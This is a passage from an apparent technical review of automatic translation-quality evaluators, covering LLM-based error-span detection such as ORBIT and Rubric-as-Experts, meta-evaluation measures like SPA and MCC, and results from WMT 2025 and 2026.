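Other researchers change which errors the model checks for. *Rubric-as-Experts* selects a few relevant error types from the full MQM hierarchy for each translation. For example, a text full of dates and prices may need the types for numbers and local formats but not the ones for layout.

Small trained programs make the selection in stages. The first decides whether the translation is probably free of errors and, if so, ends the evaluation. Otherwise, another chooses up to three of the seven MQM dimensions. The language model then looks for errors using short descriptions of a few error types within those dimensions, and another program decides whether the model should try again with a longer list.

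The table shows results for Chinese to English with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Recall is the share of words marked by human raters that the model also marked, and precision is the share of words marked by the model that the raters also marked.

| Error types in the prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed list | 53.6 | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| A short list | 65.6 | 14.8 | 24.2 |
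| The longest list | 76.5 | 10.9 | 19.1 |
| Types chosen by the language model itself | 51.6 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Types chosen by the trained programs | 69.8 | 22.3 | 33.8 |

With longer lists, the model found more errors but also produced so many false positives that F1 fell below the result with no list. One Chinese sentence in the study mentions the cultural backgrounds of China and the West, which the translation turns into "the cultural context of the Midwest". With no list, the model found only a ninth of the words that raters had marked in the translation. With the longest list, it found all of them, but more than two thirds of the words it marked were false positives.

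Choosing the right categories can explain only part of the final F1 of 33.8. Skipping translations that probably have no errors improved the score too, because it avoids false marks whatever the categories are. The programs also learned from WMT's annotations of the same year's data, so they may reflect those raters' habits. When the language model chose its own error types without this training, F1 rose slightly for Chinese to English and not at all for English to German.

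### Inserted errors

If real annotations have gaps, a developer can deliberately add errors to a good translation, so that the exact location of each error is known. *XQ-MEval* (2026) does this for translations from English into nine languages, including Lao and Sinhala, for which expert annotation is hard to obtain.

GPT-4o inserts one major error at a time into a trusted translation. In one Japanese sentence about a lawsuit, "waste from the UN camp" becomes "food supply from the UN camp". Native speakers reject changes that don't produce the intended error. Software then combines up to five non-overlapping errors in one translation. Each major error counts for five points, so a translation with three has a known MQM score of 15.

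Pairs like these could be used to train an evaluator because they include the location and severity of each error, but the researchers use them only for testing. They found that evaluators such as COMET score translations with the same number of major errors differently depending on the language, and that each extra error lowers the score more in some languages than in others. A company that averages COMET scores over several languages may therefore choose the wrong system. Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced the problem.

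Inserted errors would be a narrow basis for training an automatic evaluator. XQ-MEval contains only additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text, which together make up 46.3% of the errors in existing MQM data. All of its errors are major, so an evaluator trained on them would not learn to detect punctuation errors or awkward style. Native speakers also said that several errors combined in one sentence could look unnatural.

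### Human labels and machine labels

Cohere trained a model to detect errors, as one of several skills for its translation model North Small Translate. In preliminary experiments, a model trained on human labels alone was only marginally better than the baseline and far behind the best evaluators. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the human annotations were inconsistent, but they give no figures and didn't test this explanation.

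This explanation is plausible because raters agree little on error spans and miss many errors. When the training data comes from several raters, the same awkward phrase will be marked in one text and accepted in another. But too little data or a poorly chosen training method could also have produced the result.

Cohere instead had a strong language model mark errors in real machine translations, then trained a model on those marks. These marks are probably more consistent than those of many different people, but the trained model can learn to miss the same errors as the first model. Cohere had a similar problem when it used a language model's judgements to reward better translations during training. The results got worse for a few languages with little training data, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judging model's weakness in those languages.

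Cohere also used error annotations to train its model North Small Translate to translate. One language model marked the errors in a draft and another corrected them, for up to ten rounds or until no major error remained. Cohere then trained North Small Translate to prefer the corrected version to its own draft. The training stage that mainly used such pairs raised the model's average score from a language model judge on WMT's 2025 texts from 76.2 to 80.1.

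### How the designers of ORBIT tested their choices

Most of these evaluators differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared these design choices one at a time and combined the best into an evaluator called ORBIT. The study used 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024 and 2025. Three professional translators independently annotated each translation under RATE, the human protocol with five severity grades.

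The researchers used two of the three experts' annotations as the correct answers. They scored the third expert and every program by comparing their marks with each of these two sets and averaging the results. A mark counted as correct if it shared at least one character with a mark in that set.

Prompts based on the RATE guidelines generally found more errors than prompts based on the MQM or ESA guidelines. A short version of the guidelines was enough if the prompt also included good examples.

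The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With detailed instructions but no examples, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 39.3. Adding examples from WMT's ESA annotations lowered this to 37.0, while adding examples that several experts had discussed and agreed on raised it. Two examples that together covered most error types and severities raised it to 44.8. These results give some support to Cohere's suspicion about human labels, but WMT's raters also mark far fewer errors than RATE's experts, so their examples may have led the model to mark too few errors.

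GPT-5.4 found the most major errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the experts' ranking of translations. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per translation, while the experts marked about five, and only 17% of its marks were correct.

Popov and colleagues found that showing a model two translations of the same source together improved its rankings for accuracy and fluency but not its F1 for error spans. They found no significant effect from reversing the order of the pair, whereas Lu and colleagues had found in 2023 that ChatGPT ranked eight translations quite differently when they reversed the order.

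Using separate requests for errors of meaning and errors of form didn't help. Combining the error marks of three different models helped most, and running one model three times helped somewhat less. Adding two weaker models to the three brought in too many false marks.

The single-request version of ORBIT uses GPT-5.4 with short instructions and two examples. In the combined version, Claude Opus 4.6 merges its own marks with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column shows how often each evaluator ranked two translations of the same source in the experts' order, using MQM scores converted from RATE.

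| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| Russian speaker without translation training | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 68.0% |
| WMT's own rater | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM prompt with GPT-5.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7% |
| ORBIT, single request | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0% |
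| ORBIT, combined | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3% |

### Is ORBIT as good as an expert?

Popov and colleagues call ORBIT's error detection expert-level because its F1 is higher than the third expert's. The combined version also matched or beat that expert at ranking translations by accuracy and fluency, but not by MQM score.

The result depends on how strictly the marks are scored. Under the lenient measure, a program that highlights a whole clause gets full credit even if the expert highlighted only one word in it. A stricter measure penalizes highlighting too much or too little. On this measure, the third expert's F1 falls to about 40, while single-request ORBIT gets 36.8 with Claude and 39.6 with Gemini. When GPT-5.4 judged whether two marks described the same error, the expert got 53.1 and the combined version of ORBIT got 56.4, but GPT-5.4 is also one of the models in that version. ORBIT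 therefore seems about as good as an expert at noticing errors, but worse at marking exactly where they begin and end.

The comparison is also between three merged opinions and one person's work, and three experts who merged their marks would probably do better than any one of them. The researchers also chose ORBIT's design based on its results on these same 600 translations, so its scores look a little better than they would on new texts.

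Popov and colleagues also ran ORBIT on five more language pairs without changing the instructions or the Russian examples, which is a better check of the design. The table gives F1 for error spans. The "MQM" and "ESA" prompts are adapted from the guidelines for human raters and contain no examples.

| Language pair and human protocol | Second human rater | MQM prompt | ESA prompt | ORBIT, single request | ORBIT, combined |
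|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 42.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 27.2 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 22.6 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| English–Chinese, ESA | 16.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

The short instructions and carefully agreed examples also worked well on the MQM data. The Russian examples worked at least as well as examples in the language pair being tested, so the care taken over the examples seems to matter more than their language. Combining models helped less than it had for Russian.

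On the ESA data, ORBIT did worse than the plain ESA prompt in all three language pairs. It still found more of the major errors than a second human rater did, but most of its marks matched nothing the raters had marked. For English to Italian, only 11.6% of single-request ORBIT's marks counted as correct. The ESA raters marked few errors, so some of ORBIT's apparent mistakes may be real errors that they missed, though the F1 scores can't show how many.

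Having one expert annotate 10,000 translations under RATE would cost about $48,920, compared with $1,720 for combined ORBIT and $85 for the single-request version. Popov and colleagues say in their abstract that ORBIT is roughly 20 times cheaper, but these figures make combined ORBIT 28 times cheaper. Annotation by the people without translation training would cost about $6,500, only four times as much as combined ORBIT. These figures exclude the expert work of preparing the examples and testing the design.

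A company could also use ORBIT to help experts rather than replace them. When experts reviewed their own annotations alongside ORBIT's, the number of errors they marked rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per translation, and they gave lower scores for accuracy and fluency. Popov and colleagues didn't check whether the added marks were correct, and the experts may have accepted some of ORBIT's mistakes, as Riley's raters sometimes accepted planted errors.

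### What categories contribute

Automatic evaluators make almost no use of error categories in scoring. Categories affect the scores that COMET and MetricX are trained to predict only if the formula that produces those scores uses them, as when Google gives minor punctuation errors a lower weight. xCOMET labels error spans by severity but not by category. Prompted evaluators may be asked for categories, but their scores usually depend only on the number of major and minor errors, so relabelling a mistranslation as a terminology error doesn't change the score.

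Categories could still help indirectly by making a language model look for errors it would otherwise miss. The longest list in *Rubric-as-Experts* did this, but it also produced many false marks. Popov and colleagues also tested RATE instructions of different lengths with GPT-5.2, measuring F1 for error spans.

| RATE instructions | No worked examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without category definitions | 34.2 | 45.7 |
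| With category definitions | 31.2 | 44.9 |
| With definitions and sample errors for each | 39.3 | 44.8 |

Results got worse with definitions alone but improved with sample errors. Once the prompt included two full worked examples, all three versions did about equally well. Categories were more useful for choosing those examples, since the researchers picked a pair that covered most error types.

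The ESA prompt, which has no categories, also found errors at least as well as the MQM prompt in all five language pairs in the earlier table, including the two that human raters annotated with MQM. This is fairly good evidence that a language model can find errors without categorizing them. But the two prompts differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. For the English-to-Russian rankings, the better prompt depended on the model.

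Cohere tried a much simpler division, asking GPT-5.4 to judge fluency and adequacy separately and averaging the two scores. This raised the model's agreement with people only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.0%. Kocmi and colleagues valued the separate scores more for showing what kind of problem a translation had.

Categories may be more useful for correcting a translation. MQM-APE gives the language model each error's category along with the marked words, to indicate whether it should restore missing information or correct the grammar. MQM-APE did not test whether the corrections get worse without the category. Cohere trained North Small Translate to mark errors either with or without categories, so running it both ways on the same translations would test fairly directly whether naming an error helps a program find or correct it.

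## Testing automatic evaluators against human error annotations

To test an automatic evaluator, researchers run it on translations that people have already judged and measure how closely its output matches those judgements, a process called meta-evaluation. One set of MQM annotations provides error spans, a score for each segment based on the error penalties, and a ranking of systems based on their average scores. An evaluator can match one of these well and another badly.

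### Comparing systems

The simplest measure for systems is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the evaluator and the raters rank in the same order. Without ties, it is a rescaled Kendall's tau, so a tau of 0.67 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.83. It counts every pair equally, even when the raters' scores for the two systems are so close that their order is mostly due to chance.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) also takes into account how clear each difference is. Shayegh and colleagues give the formula as

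SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p from the raters − p from the evaluator|).

Each p comes from a permutation test. Researchers repeatedly swap the two systems' scores on random segments and count how often the first system leads by at least its actual margin. A p near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a p near 1 means it is clearly worse, and a p near 0.5 means no visible difference. The values here are invented.

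| Pair | p from raters | p from evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.66 |
| A against C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C against B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Reversing A and C lowers the evaluator's score only slightly, because the raters saw little difference between them. Giving A only a slight lead over B lowers the score more, because the raters saw a clear lead.

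### Ties between segments

At the segment level, researchers compare translations of the same source two at a time. Good systems produce many translations with no marked errors, and these all get the same MQM score. But most trained evaluators give scores with many decimal places and almost never produce a tie.

Suppose a source has four translations, A, B, C and D. The raters find no errors in A, B or C and one major error in D, so three of the six pairs are ties.

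| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| First evaluator | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Second evaluator | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

If only exactly equal scores count as ties, both evaluators get three of the six pairs right. If researchers ignore the pairs that the raters tied, both get all three remaining pairs right. Neither method shows that the first evaluator is better, although the second evaluator wrongly puts a large gap between A and C.

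Tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, and uses the threshold that gives each evaluator its highest accuracy. With a threshold of 0.05, the first evaluator gets all six pairs right. The second gets at most four right, because any threshold wide enough to tie A and C also ties D with B and C.

A weakness of the measure is that a program can get three of the six pairs right here by giving every translation the same score. Shayegh and colleagues also cite research that found tie calibration unreliable, and they test evaluators only on systems, where exact ties are rare.

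### A different key, a different winner

For Chinese to English in 2020, WMT's crowd ranking of translation systems had a tau of 0.00 with the MQM ranking that Freitag and colleagues later collected. An evaluator that reproduced the crowd's ranking would therefore have had a perfect correlation with WMT's results and a correlation of zero with MQM. When they replaced WMT's scores with MQM scores, the order of the evaluators changed, and many of them agreed with MQM better than the crowd workers did. If the MQM ranking is the more accurate one, developers had been tuning their evaluators to match crowd judgements that were less accurate than the evaluators' own scores.

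Human annotations can also be incomplete, which can make an automatic evaluator appear to find a larger share of errors than it does. In the RATE study, Popov and colleagues tested two evaluators, xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o, against two sets of human annotations of the same translations. The evaluators covered 81–85% of the errors that WMT's ESA raters had marked, but only 33–44% of those that the RATE translators had marked.

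MQM totals mostly reflect adequacy, and Shayegh and colleagues found that this depends partly on which systems WMT happened to include. In five WMT test sets, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency in 26–33% of pairs. An evaluator can't match both rankings in those pairs, and it scores better against MQM totals if it follows adequacy. This could also affect the translation systems that developers later tune with that evaluator.

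To change the balance, Shayegh and colleagues added artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency. The MQM total's agreement with adequacy alone fell from 96% of system pairs to 80%, while its agreement with fluency alone stayed about the same, at 73% compared with 76%. By their measure, the total's clear tilt towards adequacy became a slight tilt towards fluency. They didn't try to remove the part of the tilt that comes from experts penalising errors of meaning more heavily, because they see it as a judgement about translation and not an accident of sampling.

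Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, instead give the real systems different weights to reach whatever balance the user wants, without letting the weight concentrate on a few of them. This would suit a publisher of novels, who might want an evaluator that judges fluency well. But someone still has to choose the balance, because it can't be determined from the data.

### WMT 2025: systems and segments

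The 2025 test included 48 evaluators. Lavie and colleagues report these averages for the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Evaluator | How it works | Systems (SPA) | Segments (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, prompted, with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
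| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

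Language models were best at ranking systems, but three older measures were best at comparing segments. This surprised the organisers, since trained evaluators had beaten such measures in recent years. They say the difficult texts, longer segments and wider range of languages may have caused the result, but that it needs more analysis.

Ties probably explain much of the language models' poor segment results. The organisers use a program called Sentinel-src as a check and deliberately withhold the translation from it, so it gives all translations of a source the same score and is right only when the raters tied two of them. Its accuracy of 0.193 therefore means that the raters tied about 19% of the pairs. A program that ordered every pair at random, without ties, would be right on about half of the rest, or 40% of all pairs. Claude 4 did worse than that, although it ranked whole systems well.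 The most likely reason is that it gave many different translations the same round score. Calibration can't fix this, because it can only add ties to an evaluator's scores, not break existing ones.

Sentinel-cand did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on segments, even though it can't check whether a translation matches its source. This is a good reason to doubt that the segment ranking reflects how well evaluators check meaning.

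The older measures also depended on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs whose reference ranked first in the human evaluation with three whose reference ranked much lower. The SPA of YiSi-1, chrF, BERTScore and two versions of BLEU was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in the second group. Ten evaluators that don't use references did better there by 0.11 to 0.20. A company with no reference, or a poor one, therefore can't rely on chrF's good average.

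The organisers also tested whether evaluators could detect complete failures, defined as translations that raters scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human rater reached an F1 of 98% and GPT-4.1 reached 84%. Many evaluators got exactly 76%, as did Sentinel-src. A program could match that score by calling every translation a failure, since about 60% of them were. For Serbian, where some systems used the wrong alphabet, the second rater reached 86% and GPT-4.1 74%, but several evaluators scored below 20%.

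### Finding the errors themselves

WMT 2025 also compared programs' error spans with the raters' spans. Lavie and colleagues report an average character F1 of 9.1% to 13.5% for the programs and 47.5% for a second human rater. The programs' averages match the results listed for each language pair, but the human results for the 14 pairs with a second rater average 40.0%, not 47.5%.

Even that figure depends heavily on four languages. For Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian, many translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, or were so bad that raters marked whole segments as errors, and two people easily agree on such cases. GemSpanEval, a version of Google's Gemma model trained on MQM annotations, had the highest average among the programs.

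| Average character F1 | Second rater | GemSpanEval |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 language pairs | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian | 72.2% | 20.2% |
| The other ten | 27.1% | 10.1% |

The programs did clearly worse than people, but both scored low on ordinary errors. For English to Japanese and English to Chinese, the second rater reached only about 12%, and the program AIP reached 10.1% and 8.9% respectively.

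The ranking of programs also depends on how researchers average F1 scores. WMT's official score pools all the characters in a language pair, so a long paragraph marked as entirely wrong counts for hundreds of characters. Researchers can instead compute F1 for each segment and average the results. This raises the score of AIP, which uses OpenAI's reasoning models, from 11.6% to 30.3% and moves it from fourth to first among the two baselines and three main entries. GemSpanEval stays at 13.5% and falls from first to last.

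Popov and colleagues warn in the ORBIT study that averaging by segment has its own bias, because it can give too high a score to programs that miss many errors. Suppose a program finds the only error in one segment and one of ten in another, and marks nothing else. Its F1 is 1 for the first segment and 0.18 for the second, an average of 0.59. If researchers pool the errors, its F1 is only 0.31. Researchers can average by segment to learn how the program does on a typical segment, or pool the errors to learn how many of them it finds.

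### WMT 2026

In 2026, WMT tested automatic evaluators against cESA judgements, which raters made with several translations on screen at once. At the segment level, it replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which correlates the differences between an evaluator's scores with the differences between the raters' scores for translations shown on the same screen. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) quotes some of the official results for the eight priority language pairs.

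| Evaluator | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

Language models now led at the segment level as well as the system level. They are much newer than those in the 2025 test, but the change of measure probably helped them too. PDP penalizes a metric only slightly for giving two slightly different translations the same score, while tie-calibrated accuracy penalizes this as much as putting them in the wrong order. The languages, human protocol and references also changed, so the two years' results don't show how much the models themselves improved.

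Good results don't seem to require the largest models. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' report with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

Tencent also tested its own evaluator, TransRubric, on the same data outside the competition. It scored 0.744 for segments and 0.920 for systems. Its average was 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the official Gemini 3.6 Flash entry, which used the same underlying model. This small lead is weak evidence that TransRubric's rubric improves the scores.

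The new task for 2026 was to detect error-free segments, those that a company could publish without having anyone check them. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a very cheap program designed for this kind of sorting. WMT scores the programs' yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of error-free segments that the program approves, TN is the number of faulty ones it rejects, FP is the number of faulty ones it approves, and FN is the number of error-free ones it rejects. MCC is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

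Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments are error-free. A program that rejects everything is right 80% of the time but saves no work, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 by convention. Another program approves 200 segments, 120 of them correctly. It is right 84% of the time, and its MCC is (120 × 720 − 80 × 80) / 160,000 = 0.5. The higher MCC reflects the second program's usefulness, but 40% of the segments it approves still contain errors. MCC also treats publishing a faulty segment and checking a good one unnecessarily as equal mistakes, although the first is far worse in a patient leaflet.

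Relying on human annotations as the answer key is a particular problem when testing whether evaluators can identify error-free segments, because a single missed error causes a faulty segment to be labelled error-free. In Almaghout and colleagues' analysis of WMT's 2025 data, human agreement on which segments had no errors had an F1 of only 0.47.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes an evaluator that derives its answers to all three tasks from a single list of errors. It calls a segment error-free only if the list is empty, so one false error, such as an unnecessary comment about style, makes it reject a correct segment.

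### Unfamiliar subject matter

Most evaluators are trained on WMT data and then tested on more of it. To find out how well they work on other texts, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, collected 18,800 human error span annotations for three language pairs. Their dataset, CD-ESA, covers news, which is in the evaluators' training data, and two technical fields that are not.

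Earlier studies changed the translation systems or the raters along with the subject, so a drop in agreement could have come from any of these changes. Schmidt and colleagues used the same six systems for all three subjects and, within each language pair, the same raters.

The evaluators' apparent success in the new fields, where segment-level agreement was as high as 0.69, mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between raters. On chemical texts, evaluators reached an agreement of 0.78 to 0.83, while humans reached 0.96 with one another. Averaging several raters' annotations also raised human agreement by up to 0.11, so a comparison with a single rater can make human judgement look less reliable than it is.

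Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing evaluators with human agreement on the same texts, not comparing their raw scores across subjects. The chemical result is a warning for companies that choose an evaluator by its WMT rank and then use it on safety data sheets. But the result covers only six systems, and other technical fields may be easier or harder.

### Agreeing with a rater as well as another rater does

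Agreement between human raters is a useful benchmark for an automatic evaluator, but matching it doesn't prove that the evaluator's judgements are correct. Suppose a translation has ten errors, four obvious and six subtle, and each rater finds all four obvious errors and a random two of the subtle ones. Two raters then share 4.67 of their six marks on average, for an F1 of 0.78. A program that marks only the four obvious errors has an F1 of 0.80 with any rater. It therefore agrees with the raters more than they agree with one another, even though it misses all six subtle errors.

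Two raters together find more than seven of the ten errors on average, and additional raters find more, but the program finds the same four every time it is rerun. Researchers can check whether an evaluator consistently misses the same errors by using several raters' combined marks as the answer key, or by inserting subtle errors in known locations.

Consistent scores don't prove that an evaluator is accurate. Tencent had ten professional annotators, all of whom had majored in English, score 651 translations between English and Chinese, and ran the automatic evaluator TransRubric ten times on each translation. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for TransRubric. But ten runs of one program are more like one person scoring the same text ten times than like ten people scoring it once each, and a program that gave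 every translation 80 would have a standard deviation of zero.

In Tencent's other, more informative comparison, translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the averages of the revised scores served as the answer key. TransRubric's preferred translation matched the key in 59.9% of pairs, better than seven of the ten annotators, who averaged 54.7%. The key should favour the annotators because it started from their own scores, so the result suggests that TransRubric is at least as good as a typical annotator in this group.

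### Tuning translations to the evaluator

Developers also use evaluators to improve translation programs. A program can produce 50 translations of a sentence and keep the one that the evaluator scores highest, or learn during training to produce translations that score well. Both methods improve translations as long as the evaluator scores accurately. But the highest score can also come from a translation that the evaluator overrates, and this becomes more likely as the program produces more translations to choose from.

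*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that choose their output this way. The human evaluation supports the warning, since Shy-hunyuan-MT did much worse with human raters than its automatic scores suggested. The gap doesn't prove that tuning was the cause, because automatic scores can be wrong for other reasons.

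Lavie and colleagues more directly tested the effect of tuning by recalculating SPA without the systems that might have been tuned to evaluators. The remaining systems were mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

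The largest improvements were in the evaluators that developers are most likely to tune their systems to, while chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. COMET-22 still ranked below chrF, so tuning explains only part of its poor result. Several evaluators built like COMET improved about as much, so developers can't fully avoid the problem by tuning with one evaluator and testing with a similar one.

Kanojia and colleagues had the same problem when they built references for WMT 2026. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents in up to 26 ways and used automatic evaluators to choose the best version of each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen versions as being in the wrong language. In nine of these, the detector had mistaken Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen versions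 were in the wrong language.

A penalty for the wrong language removed all these cases, but the evaluators remained poor at choosing among good translations. Over the full set of candidates, their scores had correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. Kanojia and colleagues then looked at the translations that raters had scored highest in WMT's 2025 data. MetricX-24's scores for these translations correlated with the human scores at 0.50, xCOMET's at 0.17 and CometKiwi's at 0.07.

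In WMT's 2026 human evaluation, the chosen references scored as well as the strongest systems when the method had kept a translation from a leading model, but up to 17 points lower when it hadn't. These errors can affect other evaluators' results, because those evaluators compare translations with the chosen references.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to judge a system with any evaluator used in its training. Human ratings are a safer check, especially when a new version's automatic scores rise sharply.

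### ORBIT and the Apple study

Popov and colleagues found that ORBIT detected errors at least as well as an expert, while Almaghout and colleagues at Apple found that four language models did clearly worse than human raters on WMT data. Both studies counted two error annotations as matching if they overlapped by at least one character.

| F1 for overlapping spans | Human rater | Programs |
|---|---|---|
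| ORBIT study, English–Russian | 0.46 | 0.49 (single request), 0.52 (combined) |
| Apple study, WMT 2023 | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |

The human figures are similar, so this measure probably doesn't explain why the two results differ. Apple also used character F1, which penalizes programs more because they are poor at locating where errors begin and end. ORBIT, too, was worse than the expert at marking exact boundaries.

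The models and prompts explain part of the difference. Apple tested older or smaller models with little or no reasoning, while ORBIT's single-request version uses GPT-5.4. The two examples in ORBIT's prompt seem to have mattered even more than the model, since adding them raised F1 more than switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did.

The results also depend on the raters. RATE's translators mark far more errors than WMT's ESA raters do, so a program that marks many errors is more likely to match the translators' annotations. This may be why ORBIT did worse than a plain ESA prompt on the three language pairs with ESA annotations.

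Those three pairs also left out the languages in which human raters agree most. Apple's 2025 data included Egyptian Arabic, Maasai, Bhojpuri and Serbian, where people readily recognise a translation that is wrong throughout. Apple's models failed to recognise such translations in Arabic, and Popov and colleagues didn't test whether ORBIT can.

The two results are therefore compatible. A strong model with a well-designed prompt can match one careful expert at noticing errors in English-to-Russian translations, and weaker models with simpler prompts can fail badly in other languages. Running ORBIT on Apple's translations, and running Apple's prompts with GPT-5.4 on the Russian translations, would show how much of the difference comes from the evaluators and how much from the languages and raters.
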